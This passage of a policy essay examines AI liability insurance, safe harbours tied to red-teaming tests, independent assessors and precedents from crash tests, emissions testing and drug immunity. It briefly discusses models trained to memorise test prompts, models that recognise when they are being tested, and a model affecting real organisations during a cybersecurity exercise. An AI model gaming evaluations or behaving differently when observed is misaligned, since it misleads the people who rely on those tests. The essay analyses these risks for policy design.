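The insurance application might ask whether the chatbot has failed an adversarial test in the past year. The manager who fills it in might answer no, thinking of the final round of 520 prompts and forgetting that the chatbot failed earlier rounds, before the fixes. When the injured customer sued, the insurer would investigate and find the reports from those rounds.

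In the United States, an insurer can generally rescind a policy, treating it as if it had never existed, if the application contained a material misstatement. A misstatement is usually material if the truth would have changed the insurer's decision or the price. States differ on whether an honest mistake is enough. If the insurer rescinds the policy, it returns the premium and doesn't pay the claim. The insured company may then be unable to afford to compensate a customer who is suing it.

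Cyber insurance provides a close precedent. In 2022, Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind a policy it had sold to International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The company had stated that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Travelers said it learned after a ransomware attack that only the company's firewall had this protection. The two sides agreed to rescind the policy, so the judge did not decide whether the statement was false.

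Statements about AI tests are even easier to get wrong. "We red-team every version" may be true when the company signs the application and false a month later, if the developer updates the model. Whether the company must report the change depends on the policy. A company should attach the full test record to the application instead of summarising it in a word, and should ask what the insurer means by "failed".

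English law, which governs many policies sold in London, treats honest mistakes by businesses less harshly. Under the Insurance Act 2015, if the misstatement was neither deliberate nor reckless and the insurer would still have sold the policy but at a higher premium, the insurer can reduce the payment in proportion to the premium shortfall. If the chatbot company paid $40,000 for a policy that should have cost $80,000, the insurer could pay half of the claim.

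The application can also hurt the company in the customer's lawsuit, because the customer can request it in discovery and compare it with the test logs.

### Is an insurer's acceptance evidence of care?

Federal Rule of Evidence 411 bars evidence that someone did or didn't have liability insurance when it is offered to prove whether they acted negligently or otherwise wrongfully. The company therefore can't try to show it was careful by telling the jury that a respected insurer examined its tests and agreed to cover it. The rule also stops the customer from arguing that the company was careless because no insurer would cover it.

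An insurer's decision to cover an AI system would be weak evidence that the system is safe. A policy shows only that the insurer thought the premium was enough for the risk it covered, given the policy's limit and exclusions. Insurers cover 18-year-old drivers, for example, at high premiums and without thinking them careful.

Rule 411 doesn't keep the underlying tests out of evidence, so the customer could still use a failed AIUC test to show that the company knew of a danger. The judge might exclude only the fact that the tests were for insurance. The rule also lets a court admit evidence of insurance for other purposes, such as showing that a witness is biased, so a tester from AIUC who praised the chatbot in court could face questions about AIUC's share of the insurance profits.

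### Will insurers make AI safer?

People who hope insurers will make AI safer often cite fire insurance as a precedent. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Benjamin Franklin founded a fire insurer in Philadelphia in 1752 that encouraged brick buildings, spread fire-prevention practices and improved firefighters' equipment. Trout explains that an insurer might do this when homeowners wouldn't because a fireproof house also protects its neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street benefits from all of that protection. Car insurers later paid for crash tests for similar reasons.

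Cyber insurance is a better comparison for AI, because the technology changes quickly and attackers adapt to defences. Its record is mixed. Trout, who now works at AIUC but did his research before joining, points out that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. They have also agreed to require certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. CSIS, however, says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security that would let insurers reduce risk rather than just price it.

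Both can be partly right. An outside scan can find an exposed server, but it can't easily show whether every administrator uses a second login step. In the Travelers case, the insurer required the right protection but discovered only after the attack that its customer mostly didn't have it.

Trout also notes that cyber insurance is profitable overall, which shows that insurers can set adequate prices, but not that they reduced the number of attacks. An insurer can make money by charging every large company a lot, even if none of them becomes safer. Trout replies that even crude prices help, because premiums rise as a company deploys its product more widely, which discourages excessive risk. This is true, but the rising premiums discourage careful companies as much as careless ones.

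Insurers can even make it harder for companies to learn what went wrong. Trout writes that after some cyberattacks, lawyers provided by insurers stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. An AI insurer would have the same reason to keep a damaging test report from spreading. Trout thinks only disclosure laws and clearer liability can fix this. He is responding to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who doubt that liability insurers will price AI risks in ways that encourage companies to reduce them.

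AI insurers have one advantage over home insurers, who can't burn down a house to test it before insuring it. They can attack a chatbot cheaply before they insure it, and they could repeat the tests every quarter to notice when the system gets worse. Insurers will therefore probably get many companies to adopt cheap safeguards that are easy to check, such as a filter on dangerous advice.

Insurers have much less influence over the underlying models than over the products built on them. A chatbot company's insurer can demand a filter, but it can't make the model's developer retrain the model. The developer's own insurers could, but their cover is small compared with the damage a leading model might do. An insurer that will pay at most $50 million has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount.

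For catastrophic risks, Trout suggests that AI developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as American nuclear operators have. He credits nuclear insurers with helping to make plants safer and with judging the risk well from very little data. By the 1970s, they expected a serious incident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, which was roughly right, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. But nuclear operators mostly run similar plants and don't compete to build the most powerful reactor. AI developers would have to let a body run by their rivals inspect their unreleased models. If the mutual saw only finished system cards, it would know little more than the public.

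## Would test-based legal protection lock in weak tests?

If a statute protects companies from lawsuits when they pass a test, the legislature has to amend the statute to strengthen the test, and the companies that pass have a reason to oppose the amendment. An insurer that finds its tests too weak can change them when policies come up for renewal.

Suppose a state gives a company immunity from injury lawsuits if its chatbot answers a public set of 520 attack prompts without a harmful reply. Companies train their chatbots on those prompts, and soon careless companies pass as often as careful ones, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is worthless as evidence. A customer then follows a chatbot's advice on mixing cleaning products, which the prompts don't cover, and breathes poisonous gas. The judge dismisses the lawsuit before discovery, so nobody outside the company sees the records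 that would have exposed the gap in the test. When a researcher proposes a better test, the companies that pass the old one and the firm that sells the certificates lobby against it.

A weak test can become entrenched in this way only if the law names it, companies train for it, the law blocks the lawsuits that would reveal what it misses, and those who benefit are influential enough to prevent changes. Courts are unlikely to start this process themselves. Hurwitz and Lu predict that courts will leave liability decisions to engineers or standards bodies only if legislation requires it.

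### The case for protection

A company that red-teams thoroughly creates a record of its system's failures, which a claimant can use to prove that the company knew of a danger. A competitor that runs 50 easy prompts has much less to hand over. The competitor can still be negligent for missing a danger that a careful company would have discovered, but the claimant has to prove this through an expert instead of from the company's files. Legal protection could make thorough testing the cheaper choice. Even a mediocre test would find some failures that nobody would otherwise have looked for.

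Vague legal duties also favour large companies. A leading developer can pay lawyers and expert witnesses to argue that it took reasonable care, whereas a start-up with ten employees might go bankrupt defending a lawsuit it would have won. A published test would give the start-up a standard it could afford to meet.

The best-known proposal comes from Fathom, a nonprofit. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that Fathom wants states to set up voluntary certification by outside panels and give companies some immunity if they prove they follow safety standards. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that government can't keep pace with the technology and that nobody can trust industry to evaluate itself. Government would set the safety outcomes, and licensed private bodies would compete to verify that companies meet them. The statute wouldn't name a test, so the verifiers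 could update their tests without waiting for the legislature.

Supporters can also question how much lawsuits reveal, because lawsuits take years and companies often settle before trial, as the defendants in *Garcia* reportedly did. But even a lawsuit that settles can put useful information on the public record early, as the complaints about OpenAI's shortened testing did.

*Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's NTIA, reports that only a small minority of commenters discussed AI safe harbours, and that some of them doubted AI companies should be sheltered from liability for harm. Several wanted protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. One commenter warned of "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to evade liability.

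### Does the threat of liability stop companies testing?

Economic theory somewhat strengthens the supporters' case. In 2012, the law and economics scholars Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell analysed a model in which companies decide whether to investigate the risks of their products. In the model, a duty to disclose the results can lead companies to investigate less, because they risk more by investigating when they can't keep bad results private.

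Evidence from environmental law gives less support to the idea that legal protection encourages testing. In the 1990s, many American states gave companies a legal privilege or immunity for environmental audits, in which a company checks its own plants for violations. The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed plants in 1998 and found little sign that these laws led to more auditing, plausibly because companies already had good reasons to audit, such as avoiding fines and accidents. AI developers similarly need to red-team their models to find out what to fix.

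There is better evidence that liability affects what companies write down and publish. In more than 60 interviews, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods found that lawyers often told investigators of cyberattacks not to make written recommendations or produce a final report. In September 2025, current and former Meta employees told the US Senate that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality, which Meta denied.

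New York City's law on AI hiring tools suggests that companies also choose which results to publish. Since 2023, employers that use such tools have had to commission yearly bias audits and post the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers found audit reports from only 18, and nearly all the published audits passed a common rule-of-thumb test for discrimination. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so some with bad results may have concluded that it didn't. The researchers couldn't tell how many did this.

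Leading AI developers still publish some embarrassing failures even though they face lawsuits. Anthropic, for instance, reported that Mythos 5 had affected real organisations during a cybersecurity exercise. Nobody outside the companies can count the failures they haven't published.

On this evidence, a legislature worried about discouraging companies from testing should first protect honest record-keeping and disclosure. Immunity from liability for injuries is a much larger concession, and nobody has shown that companies need it in order to test.

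### Crash tests and emissions tests

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by car insurers, introduced a "small overlap" crash test in 2012. The outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour, as if the car had clipped a tree. At first, about 10 per cent of vehicles earned a good rating and 40 per cent a poor one. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reports that 13 manufacturers responded by making structural changes to 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating.

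The institute then took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them on the passenger side. One would have earned a good rating, three acceptable, two marginal and one, the Toyota RAV4, poor. The barrier pushed 13 inches farther into the RAV4's passenger side than it had into the driver's side. Some manufacturers had evidently strengthened mainly the side that the institute tested. The institute had encouraged them to fix the driver's side first because every car on the road has a driver.

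An older test, in which the impact covers 40 per cent of the car's front, didn't produce the same gap. The RAV4 and the Honda CR-V did about as well on the passenger side as on the driver's side. The institute's Becky Mueller pointed out that many models are designed for a global market, and countries that drive on the left run this test on the other side of the car. Manufacturers couldn't satisfy every tester by strengthening one side.

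In 2017, the institute began rating passenger-side protection too. *10 Cars Pass IIHS' New Passenger-Side Crash Test* reports that 10 of the first 13 mid-size cars earned a good rating. By 2023, virtually every vehicle earned one on both sides, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023). The same study found that drivers of vehicles with a good driver-side rating were 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor.

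Carmakers therefore built for the test, but drivers became safer and the institute closed the gap within about five years. It helped that the test belonged to insurers, who pay for injuries, and that a good rating never stopped an injured passenger from suing.

Training a chatbot to pass a test probably improves safety less than designing a car to pass a crash test. A stronger frame helps in any crash of that type, whereas a chatbot trained on 520 prompts may learn little beyond their wording. But new prompts are much cheaper than new crash tests, so a test sponsor that wants to keep ahead of AI companies can do so more easily than one trying to keep ahead of carmakers.

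Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel to models that recognise tests. Regulators could have repeated the official test for years without finding the excess emissions, which researchers at West Virginia University found by driving the cars on the road. In 2014, they reported that one Volkswagen emitted up to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. Passing the official test gave the company no immunity, and in 2016 it agreed to pay up to $14.7 billion to settle claims by American regulators and car owners.

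Europe's response to the scandal supports the fear that companies will defend a weak test. The European Commission was already preparing a road test when the scandal broke. It proposed to let new models emit up to 1.6 times the laboratory limit at first, partly because portable equipment is less accurate. Weeks after the scandal, national governments, some with large car industries to protect, raised the figure to 2.1. The carmakers had no liability shield to defend, so denying AI companies one wouldn't stop them from lobbying for lenient tests.

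### Protection for drugs, car seats and data security

Michigan's protection for drug companies came closest to a full safe harbour. Under a 1995 law, a company wasn't liable for a drug approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) if the drug and its label complied with the approval. In *Taylor v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), people who had taken diet drugs argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally given its power to a federal agency. The state's Supreme Court upheld the law.

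Michigan's law did block lawsuits. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over its painkiller Vioxx, but most Michigan patients couldn't share in the money. The law had an exception for companies that withheld required information from the FDA, but a federal appeals court held in 2004 that claimants could generally use it only if the FDA itself had found the fraud. The immunity was also very hard to remove, and several repeal attempts failed before legislators succeeded in 2023.

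Michigan doesn't show that immunity weakens tests, though. Drug companies still had to satisfy a national regulator with far stronger evidence than 520 prompts, and lawsuits in other states exposed Merck's internal documents anyway. A federal safe harbour for AI companies would block such lawsuits in every state.

Texas offers weaker protection. If a product's design meets a mandatory federal safety standard for the risk that injured the claimant, courts presume that the manufacturer isn't liable. The claimant can rebut the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld relevant information from the government.

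*Toyota v. Reavis* arose from a 2016 crash in which a car hit a family's Lexus from behind. The front seats collapsed backwards, and the two children behind them suffered serious head injuries. The federal standard for seat strength had barely changed since the 1960s. A Dallas jury awarded about $242 million in 2018, and in 2021 an appeals court held that the jury had enough evidence to find the standard inadequate. The court could consider whether the test was too weak because meeting the standard gave Toyota only a rebuttable presumption that it wasn't liable, rather than a conclusive one.

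That decision has become less reassuring for claimants. In *American Honda v. Milburn* (2024), the Texas Supreme Court overturned a large verdict for a woman paralysed in a crash, because her evidence didn't show that the federal seat-belt standard was inadequate. Someone suing over an AI system who had to meet the same requirement might need an expert to assess a testing standard's effects across the whole industry, which few injured customers could afford.

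Exposing a weak test in court also didn't get it fixed. The federal car safety agency didn't formally ask for comments on strengthening its seat standard until 2024, three years after the *Reavis* decision and decades after safety advocates first complained. Lawsuits can compensate people who were hurt because a test was too weak, but someone still has to change the test.

Ohio's 2018 cybersecurity law is the most similar to AI testing, because it also concerns software and attackers who adapt. A business has an affirmative defence to certain data-breach lawsuits if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. The law doesn't require any particular score. When a standards body revises the framework, the business has a year to conform. NIST published a major revision in February 2024, and the defence came to require it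 without new legislation in Ohio.

The Ohio law therefore avoids locking in a single test, but a company may be able to qualify with good paperwork and weak security. Few courts appear to have applied the defence, so it's hard to know whether it has made anyone's data safer. In *Will a Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Raise All Boats?*, Tschider (2024) prefers a model in which private bodies certify companies' security, with public auditors as a further check. This would make it harder to comply only on paper, but the certifiers' independence would matter much more.

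### Is red-teaming security theatre?

Some critics think the problem starts before any legislature acts. In 2024, Michael Feffer and colleagues argued that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every AI risk comes close to security theatre, which makes people feel safer without protecting them much. They accepted that red-teaming can be valuable.

Spelda and Stritecky argue more broadly that claims of AI safety became acceptable because companies performed visible security routines, even though the tests couldn't support the guarantees. They compare red-teaming with software testing. Even a simple program can have too many paths to check them all, so a tester who calls the whole program reliable is making a prediction about paths nobody ran. On their account, the routines help companies keep selling systems whose safety nobody can guarantee. A safe harbour for red-teaming would also give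 these routines legal value.

Singh and colleagues offer a partial reply, based on 26 interviews and observations of three public red-teaming events. They think prompting a system to find its failures is worthwhile, but that red teams should also examine the organisation that builds the system and the society that will use it. In other fields, red teams often find organisational weaknesses. At the chatbot company, for example, a red team might discover that nobody who sees the test results has authority to delay the launch.

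The claim that testing is theatre is most convincing when a company presents a clean result as proof of safety, and unconvincing when testers get a model to give a recipe for poisonous gas and the company adds a filter that blocks it. Negligence law also requires only reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. A legislature that wants to reward testing but not theatre should therefore consider what the company changed after the test.

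### Assessors whom the developer doesn't choose

Most proposals for legal protection rely on outside assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly built assessment system could miss the most consequential risks, neglect the harms that affect people most, or do more to protect AI companies than people. It cites New York's hiring law as an example of a rule too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

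These warnings imply conditions that a good system would have to meet. An assessor's remit must include the harms that people are likely to suffer, such as those from bad cleaning advice. Industry proposals mostly target catastrophic risk, according to a Center paper described in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The paper also warns of capture, in which companies gain control of the people meant to check them, and of "regulatory moats" that keep new competitors out. A good system must also attach consequences to findings. Bogen, who runs the Center's AI Governance Lab, says outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. Giving an official the power to order a fix would be one such tool.

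Existing commitments often don't define independence. A White House accord released on 29 September 2026 calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't specify who qualifies or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's safeguards and then write a favourable report on them. Desai's company sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualification rules, but she is right about the gap.

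Money is a large part of the problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that many assessors are small and can easily become dependent on the companies they evaluate. Testing a leading model can also cost more than a nonprofit can afford. According to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), OpenAI paid for the credits that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used to investigate a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face. The headline puts the cost at $400,000 in tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model.

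Assessors and developers also share people. The AI Evaluator Forum is a group of twelve research organisations that want to make independent AI evaluation more rigorous. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the ties between its members, their funders and the AI industry. For example, AIUC's co-founder Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board.

The forum's own independence standard includes a question about whether evaluation staff "simultaneously" work for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month or is negotiating a job there can truthfully answer no. According to Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, one evaluator was in job talks with Anthropic during an assessment of the company before it went public. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by contrast, asks authors about competing interests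 from the previous 48 months. The forum's standard also forbids a developer to control its evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor.

Bak-Coleman is a severe critic, and his evidence about the job talks came from the evaluators' own disclosures, so transparency had partly worked. A four-year exclusion would also rule out some of the best testers, since many used to work for leading developers. In an ordinary lawsuit, the other side can cross-examine an expert about such ties, and the jury can discount the testimony. If a statute makes an assessor's certificate conclusive, neither check is available, so the law would need much stricter conflict-of-interest rules from the start.

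A field experiment in Gujarat, India, shows how much it matters who chooses the assessor. Industrial plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues had some plants' auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. AI assessors would be harder to check, because there is no equivalent of taking a second reading from the same chimney, but another team could rerun a sample of their tests.

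The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes something similar for AI. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and fund the system through industry fees. The fees would be opt-in, so a developer that feared the result could stay out. The clearinghouse would work well with a safe harbour, because legal protection might give developers a good reason to join.

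Fathom's competitive market could have the opposite effect if developers can choose the most lenient verifier. California's legislature has passed S.B. 813, which Stan says will certify independent verifiers by 2028. MLex's *California enacts AI bills setting new standards for third-party audits* (2026) reports that the governor signed two bills on outside assessment in September. Certification is useful, but the state also has to watch whether the verifiers that pass the most systems win the most customers.

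### Designing protection that lets the tests change

A legislature can make it harder for companies to train for a test by leaving the score out of the law. It could instead require them to describe likely attackers, let testers adapt their attacks, retest after every major change and keep complete records. A company would struggle to meet these requirements by training a model to memorise replies, but could more easily meet them by producing paperwork. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* therefore recommends that assessors verify a developer's capability results, attack its safeguards and judge whether its framework is good enough to manage the risks, as well as checking that the developer follows it.

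If the law does require a score, the prompts should be secret and change with each test. Suppose an assessor draws 520 prompts at random from a pool of 50,000 for each test. A company that obtained and memorised one set would expect to see only about five of those prompts in the next. The assessor could publish each set after retiring it, so other experts could check its quality. In a lawsuit, the judge could let the claimant's expert see the current prompts under a confidentiality order. Fresh prompts don't help much if the model recognises it's being tested, so the assessor should also compare the results with records of real use.

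The choice between rebuttable and conclusive protection determines whether lawsuits can still reveal a gap in the tests. Rebuttable protection gives companies less certainty, but it lets a claimant get the records. The Texas experience suggests that the claimant should be able to rebut the presumption by showing that the tests didn't cover the danger that caused the injury. Requiring claimants to prove that the whole standard was inadequate makes the protection nearly conclusive against anyone without a large budget. Legislators could also offer less protection. Connecticut's 2021 cybersecurity law, for example, protects companies that follow a recognised framework from punitive damages only.

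Legal protection based on tests should expire. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues that AI governance needs continuing evaluation instead of occasional tests. A certificate that lapses after a year or a major model change would encourage this. The statute could also expire. In Michigan, opponents of drug companies' immunity took 28 years to win the vote in the legislature that ended it. If the law had expired every five years unless renewed, the companies would have had to win votes to keep it.

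Incident reports can replace some of the information lost when the law blocks lawsuits. The law could require a protected company to report every serious injury linked to its system, along with the conversation that led to it, and the assessor could add similar conversations to the next test. But the company can report only the injuries it hears about, and customers who expect no compensation have little reason to tell the company about theirs. The reports would therefore probably miss some injuries that lawsuits would reveal.

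Finally, a company should lose protection if it knew about a failure and didn't fix it. US fair-lending law has a similar rule. Since 1996, a bank has been able to test itself for discrimination, for instance by sending people who pose as loan applicants, and keep the results privileged. The privilege applies only if the bank takes appropriate corrective action when it finds a likely violation. The bank also loses the privilege if it uses the results in its own defence, so it can't show a court the good tests and hide the bad ones. A rejected applicant can still sue using other evidence.

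For AI, "fixed" would need a definition, such as passing a new test of the same weakness run by someone other than the engineer who made the change. Some failures have no complete fix, so the law could accept a documented reduction in risk, though it should not accept a decision to stop looking. If protection depended only on what a company knew, the company could keep it by testing less, so the law would also have to require a minimum amount of testing.

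Suppose all these conditions had applied when the chatbot's customer was injured. The company would have no protection if its red team had found the dangerous cleaning advice in March and it had launched without a fix. If the company had added a filter and an independent assessor had failed to get past that filter, it would start the lawsuit with a presumption in its favour. The customer could still overcome it by showing that nobody had tried the ordinary question that produced the dangerous reply.
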